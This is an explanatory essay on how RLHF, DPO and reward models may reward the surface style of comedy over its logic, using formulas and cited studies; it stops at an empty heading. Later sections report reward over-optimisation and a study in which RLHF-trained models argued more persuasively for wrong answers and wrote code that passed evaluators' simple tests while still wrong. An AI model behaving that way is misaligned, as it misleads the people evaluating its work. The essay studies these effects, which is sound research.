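# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model the style of comedy without its sense

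## What is RLHF, and what does understanding a joke involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. OpenAI used this method to make its chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. That day the Twitter user goodside (2022) shared a scene that ChatGPT had written for the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a beginner's algorithm for putting a list in order. The post spread widely, and goodside soon regretted not labelling it "Seinfeld sans jokes". When somebody replied that the banter was right but the scene lacked a final punch, goodside agreed that jokes are hard and that the model was not good at spontaneity or surprises.

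A common explanation is that RLHF taught the model what comedy sounds like but not what makes it funny. Whether this is right depends on what each stage of training can teach and on what understanding a joke requires.

### What each stage of training learns from

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of existing text, mostly from the web. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

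Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If the training text includes sitcom scripts and joke collections, as a large sample of the web will, the model learns to continue those too. As Barolo shows in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), a base model also treats an instruction as text to continue, so a request for a comic scene may produce more requests of the same sort.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token prediction as before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this step as standard practice across much of the field. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 example prompts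 to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now often use millions of examples, many of them machine-written. The model learns from these examples what an answer looks like, including its format, tone and rough length, but they don't show it how a good answer compares with a slightly better one.

In RLHF, people choose between answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, then trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how much the contractors would like that answer. The language model then answered another set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored those answers without any human ratings, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

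The reward model is trained only on the contractors' rankings, so the data is the same whether a contractor picks a comic scene because she laughed or because it has tidy stage directions.

Judged by contractors' preferences, the method worked very well. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The prompts included creative writing; one sample prompt was a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. But as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to a broader standard of what is good.

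Developers have since introduced variants of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Some teams have another AI model choose the preferred answers. Here, "preference training" means this whole family of methods, and a "tuned model" is one that has gone through SFT and usually preference training as well. Newer reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding. Jokes have no correct answer to check against, so it is hard to see how that kind of training could directly reward good ones.

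### How a joke works

Take a very small joke. "What do you call a bear with no teeth? A gummy bear."

The question leads the hearer to expect a word for an unfortunate animal, but the answer names a sweet, which at first doesn't seem to fit. Then the hearer notices that "gummy" can also mean having gums but no teeth, which accurately describes the bear. Humour researchers call the break in expectation the incongruity, and the second reading that makes sense of it the resolution. *What's in a pun?*, a study of wordplay and sound, describes two steps, in which the hearer first detects an element that does not fit and then finds a way to link it to the context. Mae West's line that marriage is a great institution, but she is not ready for an institution, works the same way.

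Replacing a word in "a gummy bear" ruins the joke, even if the new word means nearly the same in one of the old word's senses, because the joke needs both senses at once. "A toothless bear" answers the question correctly but no longer names a sweet. "A jelly bear" is still a sweet but has nothing to do with teeth. "A gummy grizzly" still describes the animal but isn't a sweet.

This complicates the distinction between style and content, which the whole argument about RLHF depends on. Style is how a text sounds and looks on the page, while content is what it says and whether that is true, coherent or funny. In most prose, replacing a word with a synonym changes the style and leaves the content mostly intact, but in a pun it destroys the content. A model could therefore get every visible habit of joke-telling right (the question, the pause, the short answer) but choose one wrong word, and produce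 a failed joke that looks almost identical to one that works.

*From incoherence to mirth* (Mayerhofer and Schacht, 2015) tested how changing the last word of a joke affects how funny it is. The researchers took 48 jokes in German and gave each two alternative last words. In one joke, a fourteen-year-old asks to be allowed to wear a bra and make-up, and the mother refuses and says to eat up the soup, "my son". Replacing "son" with "girl" makes the text an ordinary exchange, while "father" makes it nonsense. On a scale from 3 to 15, 68 people rated the jokes 8.83 on average, just below the middle of the scale, the sensible endings 5.39 and the nonsensical endings 5.5. The nonsensical endings broke the reader's expectation just as the punchlines did, but were rated about as funny as the sensible endings, which held no surprise. This is decent evidence that surprise alone is not enough to make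 a text funny, but the researchers had picked jokes that depend on reinterpretation, so the study cannot show that all humour depends on it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, incongruity is now the dominant theory of humour in both philosophy and psychology, but only some of its supporters think the pleasure lies in resolving the incongruity. The psychologist Thomas Shultz called incongruity without resolution "nonsense" rather than humour. Others reply that resolution plays a part in only some humour, and that being amused is not much like solving a puzzle. A broken expectation can also frighten or disgust people instead of amusing them. Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren propose a rival account, the benign violation theory, in which people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, harmless.

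The incongruity and resolution theory of humor has a big practical advantage for judging language models, because we can check whether a model has found both the word or line that breaks the expectation and the second reading.

### Five tests of understanding

Understanding a joke can be treated as a set of abilities that researchers can test. Someone who understands a joke can recognise that a text is a joke, rank jokes roughly as an audience would, explain why a joke works, and notice when a changed word has ruined it. They may also be able to write one. Testing these abilities is more useful than asking whether a model "really" understands a joke, since nobody agrees what would settle that question.

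A model that passes one test of understanding jokes may still fail another. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) based its tests on the *New Yorker* magazine's weekly contest, in which readers send in captions for a cartoon and the editors choose three finalists. In results updated in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 worked from written descriptions of the cartoons and picked the editors' choice from two captions 68.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for three people who tried the task. But judges preferred a human writer's explanations of the winning captions to GPT-4's in 67.7% of cases. One cartoon showed two cavepeople in a hole looking at a caveman in a cave, with a caption about disliking modern architecture. GPT-4 mistakenly took the hole, rather than the cave, to be the modern architecture.

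The ranking result also deserves some suspicion. A smaller model, which the team trained on the captions alone with no information about the cartoons, picked the editors' choice 64.5% of the time, practically level with the people. Nobody can get a joke about a picture without knowing what is in the picture. So a fair amount of what the editors liked must show in the wording of a caption, and a model can learn to spot that without getting the joke. (GPT-4 also fell behind on a second version of the task, which used the favourites of a large crowd of readers: 73.3% against 83.7% for the people.)

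The changed-word test is harder to pass on wording alone. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) made four spoiled versions of each of 200 puns, replacing the punning word with a synonym for one of its senses, a synonym for the other, a similar-sounding nonsense phrase, or a random word. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on) became "a tendency to wyvern", "to prolong", "to brag gone" and "to tick". They asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model and the best of the seven, correctly rejected only 33% of the sound-alikes, and 59% of the replacements in its easiest category. All seven were right about 80% of the time or more on ordinary sentences without puns, so they were not answering yes to everything. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may be responding as if the original word were still there.

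Familiar phrasing had a similar effect. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, and "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic" is not, but both begin in a way that many puns do. When the researchers tested the models on puns and non-puns that shared such patterns, the models mistook non-puns for puns far more often than they had on a standard collection. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The experiment shows that a model can score well at recognising puns partly by recognising the kind of sentence puns come in.

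Writing jokes is another separate ability. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that most models can identify the word a pun depends on, but tend to reuse the same few words when they write puns themselves, which researchers call "lazy pun generation". Similarly, many people who laugh in the right places during a comic scene could not have written it.

### The claim in four parts

"RLHF teaches the style of comedy without its sense" sounds like one claim. It is really four, and they need different evidence:

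1. Preference training rewards style. Raters choose partly on how an answer reads, and the model learns to produce what they choose.
2. Models reproduce the form of a genre, such as a sitcom's banter, entrances and catchphrases.
3. Models miss the logic of the genre, meaning whatever makes a line funny at that point in that scene.
4. RLHF is the cause of the gap between form and logic.

RLHF trains a model on which answers raters picked. The procedure doesn't separately measure whether an answer sounds human or sounds like *Seinfeld*, so style is rewarded only to the extent that it affects raters' choices. How much it affects them depends on the raters as much as on the models.

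The second part is the easiest to accept, since even the people who found the bubble sort scene unfunny thought the banter was right. Whether the third is true depends heavily on the model and on which of the five tests it is given, and results from 2023 cannot settle it for the models of late 2026.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth. The first three could all be true even if RLHF did not cause the gap, because a base model that never learned to build a joke would show the same gap after being taught to answer politely. Testing whether RLHF is responsible requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. The pun experiment cannot do this, since Zangari and Marcuzzo tested only models that had already been tuned. They suspect that preference training makes models too ready to agree that a sentence is a pun, but they also point to tokenization, which hides how words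 sound, and to the possibility that developers remove wordplay from the training text.

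## How does RLHF turn people's choices into a writing style?

RLHF could cause the gap between comic form and comic logic only if something in the method favoured form. A few formulas describe the method, and they show which differences between answers it can detect and how strongly it acts on them.

### From rankings to scores

Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors between four and nine answers to rank for each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. (When contractors judged the finished models, they also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as made-up facts or violent content. No box asked whether an answer was funny.)

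To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of a comparison. Each answer y to a given prompt has a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, raters choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time.

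The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave them unchanged, so a score has no natural zero. This is a problem for comedy because a contractor who reads four unfunny scenes still has to put one first, and the data looks the same as if that scene had been hilarious.

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

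−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3, 0.69 if the two are level, and 3.05 if the preferred answer trails by 3. Averaged over all the pairs, a low loss means that the scores predict the contractors' choices well.

Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not in the training data, and the models predicted their choices 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted one contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. These figures cover every kind of prompt, though, and taste in jokes may well be harder to predict than taste in summaries.

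### What the training maximises

The training algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

In this formula, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model, usually the SFT model, gives it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point by averaging log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model gives answers that were rare at the start. The number β sets how heavily the formula penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and without a penalty the language model may settle on one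 high-scoring answer.

A little algebra gives the best possible p. Written as a sum over all answers, the objective is

Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), it can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The part in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it isn't yet a probability. Call its sum Z, and let q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(p ‖ q). Training cannot change Z, and the divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when p equals q:

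p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

That factor can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose two versions of a comic scene start out equally likely, and raters choose the one with a neat closing moral 62% of the time, which is a lead of about 0.5. If β is 0.1, a value picked for illustration, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. The trained model then adds the moral more than 99% of the time, even though raters preferred the scene without it 38% of the time.

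The same arithmetic can work in favour of good jokes. If the starting model writes a limp ending 1,000 times as often as a good punchline, the punchline's reward must be higher by 6.9β for the trained model to write both equally often. With β at 0.1, that happens if raters choose the punchline over the limp ending two times in three. So the formula leaves plenty of room for RLHF to make a model funnier, as long as raters reliably choose the funnier answer and the reward model predicts those choices. In practice, though, the algorithm can only reward answers that the model writes during training, and a punchline that turns up once in a million attempts may never get a score. If its starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it.

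### Two other ways to use the same choices

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the score in terms of the two probabilities: r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. When they put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, Z cancelled, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss that the language model can train on directly:

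−log σ( β log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than standard RLHF, but it learns from the same kind of data.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, but selection shifts the mix of answers that users receive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the size of this shift as a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The user gets a good joke only if one of the N answers contains one and the reward model scores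 that answer highest.

### Does RLHF reward sounding human?

No term in the RLHF objective trains a model to sound human. Human-like phrasing comes from pretraining and SFT. The KL penalty keeps the model near that starting point, and the phrasing survives where raters like it or at least don't mind it. If raters prefer headings and disclaimers that nobody would use in conversation, the objective favours them.

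InstructGPT's training comes closest to an exception. Ouyang and colleagues added a term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for predicting its original pretraining text, in order to repair a drop in performance on standard tests such as reading comprehension and translation. The term had little effect on which answers contractors preferred. It helps preserve the model's skill at predicting mostly human-written text, but the algorithm computes it only on existing documents, not on the model's own answers.

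InstructGPT's hedging shows how a style can come from raters rather than from human speech. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors would then have favored hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly, which would have trained the language model to hedge.

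The base model, GPT-3, had other faults, such as claiming that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. But when Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a mock-Zen dialogue that ended on "the flavor of smelly feet", while InstructGPT wrote a solemn paragraph about competing theories. GPT-3's answer is funnier, though probably by accident. The researchers picked these prompts to show InstructGPT's mistakes, so they illustrate a habit but don't show how common it is.

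### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because its wording is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base it on older findings in psychology, that people come to like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Their model of a rater's score is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y) + ε

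where r_true is the actual quality of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out. The starting probability p₀ serves as a measure of familiarity, since a model trained on a huge amount of text gives conventional wording a high probability.

Putting this score into the solution for the best p gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

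where ∝ means "proportional to". The bias raises every starting probability to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers commoner and rare answers rarer.

Suppose the starting model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without any bias, training would leave these probabilities unchanged. If α/β is 2, the power is 3, and cubing them gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become about 78%, 17% and 5%. The first joke has risen from 50% to 78%, although no rater thought it the funniest.

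To become as likely as the most common joke, the rarest joke needs enough extra quality to make up a factor of (0.5/0.2)³, or 15.6. This takes a lead in r_true of 2.75β, three times the 0.92β needed without the bias. How much funnier the rare joke must be therefore depends on β. With β at 0.1, an audience without the bias would have to choose the rare joke over the common one 57% of the time. With β at 1 (and α at 2, to keep the ratio), they would have to choose it 94% of the time.

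Typicality bias should favour stock jokes over new ones rather than work against humour in general. Jokes depend on surprise, but an old joke can surprise a listener and still be very probable under a language model whose training text contained many copies of it. "A gummy bear", for example, is about the most predictable answer to the question about the toothless bear. Favouring stock jokes is a different failure from writing scenes with no jokes in them. It reduces the variety of the answers, which is a separate matter from how funny each one is.

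SFT has no such built-in bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that after SFT on limited data a model can be too repetitive or too varied, and that more examples bring its variety closer to that of the examples. In RLHF, by contrast, more comparisons from raters who prefer the familiar would only give a more accurate measure of that preference.

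### How strong is the bias?

Testing for the bias requires answers that differ in typicality but not in quality. *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a public collection in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It selects 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. It then computes how probable each answer is under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and checks whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful.

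An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Estimates using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test measured how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability, using 2,500 pairs from each of four preference collections. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because an answer's quality may itself make it more probable. Also, GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers in one of the collections.

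The HelpSteer result has a milder version of the same problem. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of the measured α could reflect a reasonable preference for good prose.

A bigger difficulty is that the regression measures α using the average log probability per token, while the theory uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the sum. To make α/β equal 2, as in the example with the three jokes, β would have to be about 0.003, or about 0.014 for jokes of 20 tokens. The HelpSteer data makes it quite likely that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't establish that the effect on a trained model is as large as in the example, and it wasn't collected to study jokes.

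### Averaging people who laugh at different things

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, as if all raters shared the same taste. Suppose that 40% of raters like sharp jokes and choose a sharp joke over a bland one 95% of the time. The other 60% choose the sharp joke only 20% of the time. Overall, raters choose the sharp joke at a rate of

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50

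The reward model's loss is lowest when the two jokes have equal scores. Training then doesn't change how often the model tells one joke relative to the other, so if the starting model told the bland joke more often, the trained model will too. The data looks the same as if every rater had tossed a coin, although hardly any of the raters in this example were indifferent.

Separate reward models for the two groups would put the sharp joke ahead by 2.9 in the first group and behind by 1.4 in the second. Averaging those scores by group size puts it ahead by 0.35, and training with β at 0.1 would then multiply its frequency relative to the bland joke by about 30. Pooling the choices gives a different result because it counts votes and ignores how firmly each group holds its preference. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a reward model fitted to mixed raters in effect carries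 out a Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Standard RLHF therefore counts votes by default, though it is debatable whether a comedy writer should count votes or strength of feeling. Separate scores are also an imperfect measure of that feeling, since choosing a joke 95% of the time is not the same as laughing hard at it.

The disagreement is also hard to detect afterwards. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so the data usually cannot show whether a second person would have chosen the other joke in a pair. They acknowledge that fitting a model to the average contractor may be undesirable where people disagree, and suggest models that users could adjust to a particular group's preferences, much as human comedians play to their own audiences.

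### One score for the whole scene

A comic scene of several hundred words can fail because of one of them. During InstructGPT's training, the reward model scored each answer once, after the last word. If the scene's big line is "a gummy grizzly" instead of "a gummy bear", the score may be lower, but it doesn't show which word was wrong. The algorithm then makes the whole scene less probable, including the parts that worked.

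With enough samples, training can still identify which parts of an answer affect its score. If scenes that share a feature tend to score higher, that feature becomes more probable while the effects of the rest average out. The algorithm also helps isolate the parts that mattered by keeping a running estimate of the final score as the answer unfolds. But this works much better for features that recur. A cheerful opening line or a character's catchphrase can appear in thousands of answers to different prompts, whereas the word that makes one pun work may matter in only one scene. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect RLHF to teach style more readily than comic logic, but experiments would have to show how large the difference is.

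Unlike the reward, the KL penalty applies at every token. It is therefore the only part of the objective that acts directly on individual words, and it pulls the model towards the words the SFT model would have used.

Comparing answers that differ in only one place would help. If a rater compares two scenes that match word for word until one ends on "bear" and the other on "grizzly", the shared words cancel out of the DPO update, which then affects only the choice of ending. But developers usually have a model write the competing answers independently, so the answers differ almost everywhere, and a rater's preference could come from any of those differences.

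### Pushing the reward too far

A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In reward over-optimisation, further training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

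In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but after a certain point the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising. For best-of-N, which the researchers tested by picking the highest-scoring of N answers, the large model's score followed the curve d(a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted it on up to 1,000 answers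 per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation.

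More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When the number of comparisons is the limit, raising the gain by about 40% requires squaring that number, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Allowing more divergence than the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of their tests, which used up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, again with a large reward model in place of people.

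Both experiments used a reward model in place of human raters, so "true" quality in them means predicted preference. For comedy there is another gap, between what raters choose and what is funny. If raters choose comic scenes for their layout and familiar banter, a perfect reward model would reproduce those choices, and neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a stricter KL penalty would make the scenes funnier.

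## Do raters reward content or the appearance of it?

What a model learns from RLHF depends on what raters notice and how well the reward model captures it. Most experiments on this use factual answers and computer programs instead of jokes, because researchers can then check whether the raters were right.

### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts came from four language models, which had summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Other crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it far less. The raters did pay attention to content, though, since six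 of the ten kinds of error lowered the ratings and the other four were rare.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in the assertive answers 2.2% of the time, while the researchers reported them 24.6% of the time. For the cautious answers, the rates were 7.1% and 12.5%. The assertive answers therefore contained more errors but seemed to crowdworkers to contain fewer, even though they had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing for and checked only a small sample.

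More assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that confidence is warranted when an answer is good. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models had different base models and training data.

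### How much of the gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to tune Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three collections of comparisons. One contained human judgements of answers to general questions, one used upvotes on a technical question site, and one consisted of conversations with machine-made preferences. The model's answers got longer in all three cases. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

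To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared answers from before and after RLHF within each band. This left 2% of the gain on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

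where L is a target length. Models trained this way beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on conversations. Ordinary RLHF managed 58%, 58% and 63%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a longer answer may simply tell the user more. The length reward also seems to have changed more than length. In the conversation setting, the longest of eight SFT answers was even longer than the answers trained with the length reward, yet it beat an ordinary SFT answer only 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to fill the space with description. Language models also judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may themselves be biased towards length. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 paper on LLM judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate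 with more concrete measures of alignment.

### One wrong word

A reward model can also miss a small error that changes the whole meaning. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. With β at 0.1, ideal training on these scores would multiply the frequency of the long wrong answer, relative to the correct one, by about six.

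The full benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bold type. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall result among nearly 40 reward models, picked the better answer 74.7% of the time when the styles matched. This rose to 89.0% when the better answer was more elaborate. When the worse answer was more elaborate, it fell to 46.6% overall, below the 50% expected from guessing, and to 28.4% on mathematics.

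The 74.7% shows that the reward model had learned something about correctness, but a difference in style could outweigh it. Not every model favored the more elaborate answer. SOLAR-10.7B, for instance, did better when the right answer was plainer (69.4%) than when it was more elaborate (57.5%). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well be less affected by style. Researchers still use the test, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a new design for reward models.

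### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. Their first task gave the model a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the second task, it had to write a program that solved a given problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

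Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

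The evaluators were fairly well qualified. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts.

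RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators accepted their answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading task and 14.3 on programming. Their own accuracy got worse:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
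| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

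Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by first arguing for one option and then ending in favour of the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read but could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues call this effect "unintended sophistry", where "unintended" means that the developers did not set out to make a misleading model. The experiment does not show that the model intended to mislead anyone. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, which would produce the same figures whether or not the model represents its answers as false. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

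In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found more mundane reasons for the result. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate removed information needed to answer the question in more than 86% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. In their own run of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

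Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

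I think the two results are compatible, because RLHF taught accuracy when the model had the passage and the reward could reflect accuracy, and taught persuasion when the model lacked the passage and the reward could not. The original study is therefore decent evidence about what happens when a reward depends on appearance, but poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary RLHF can make models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, on questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

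### Style in public chatbot rankings

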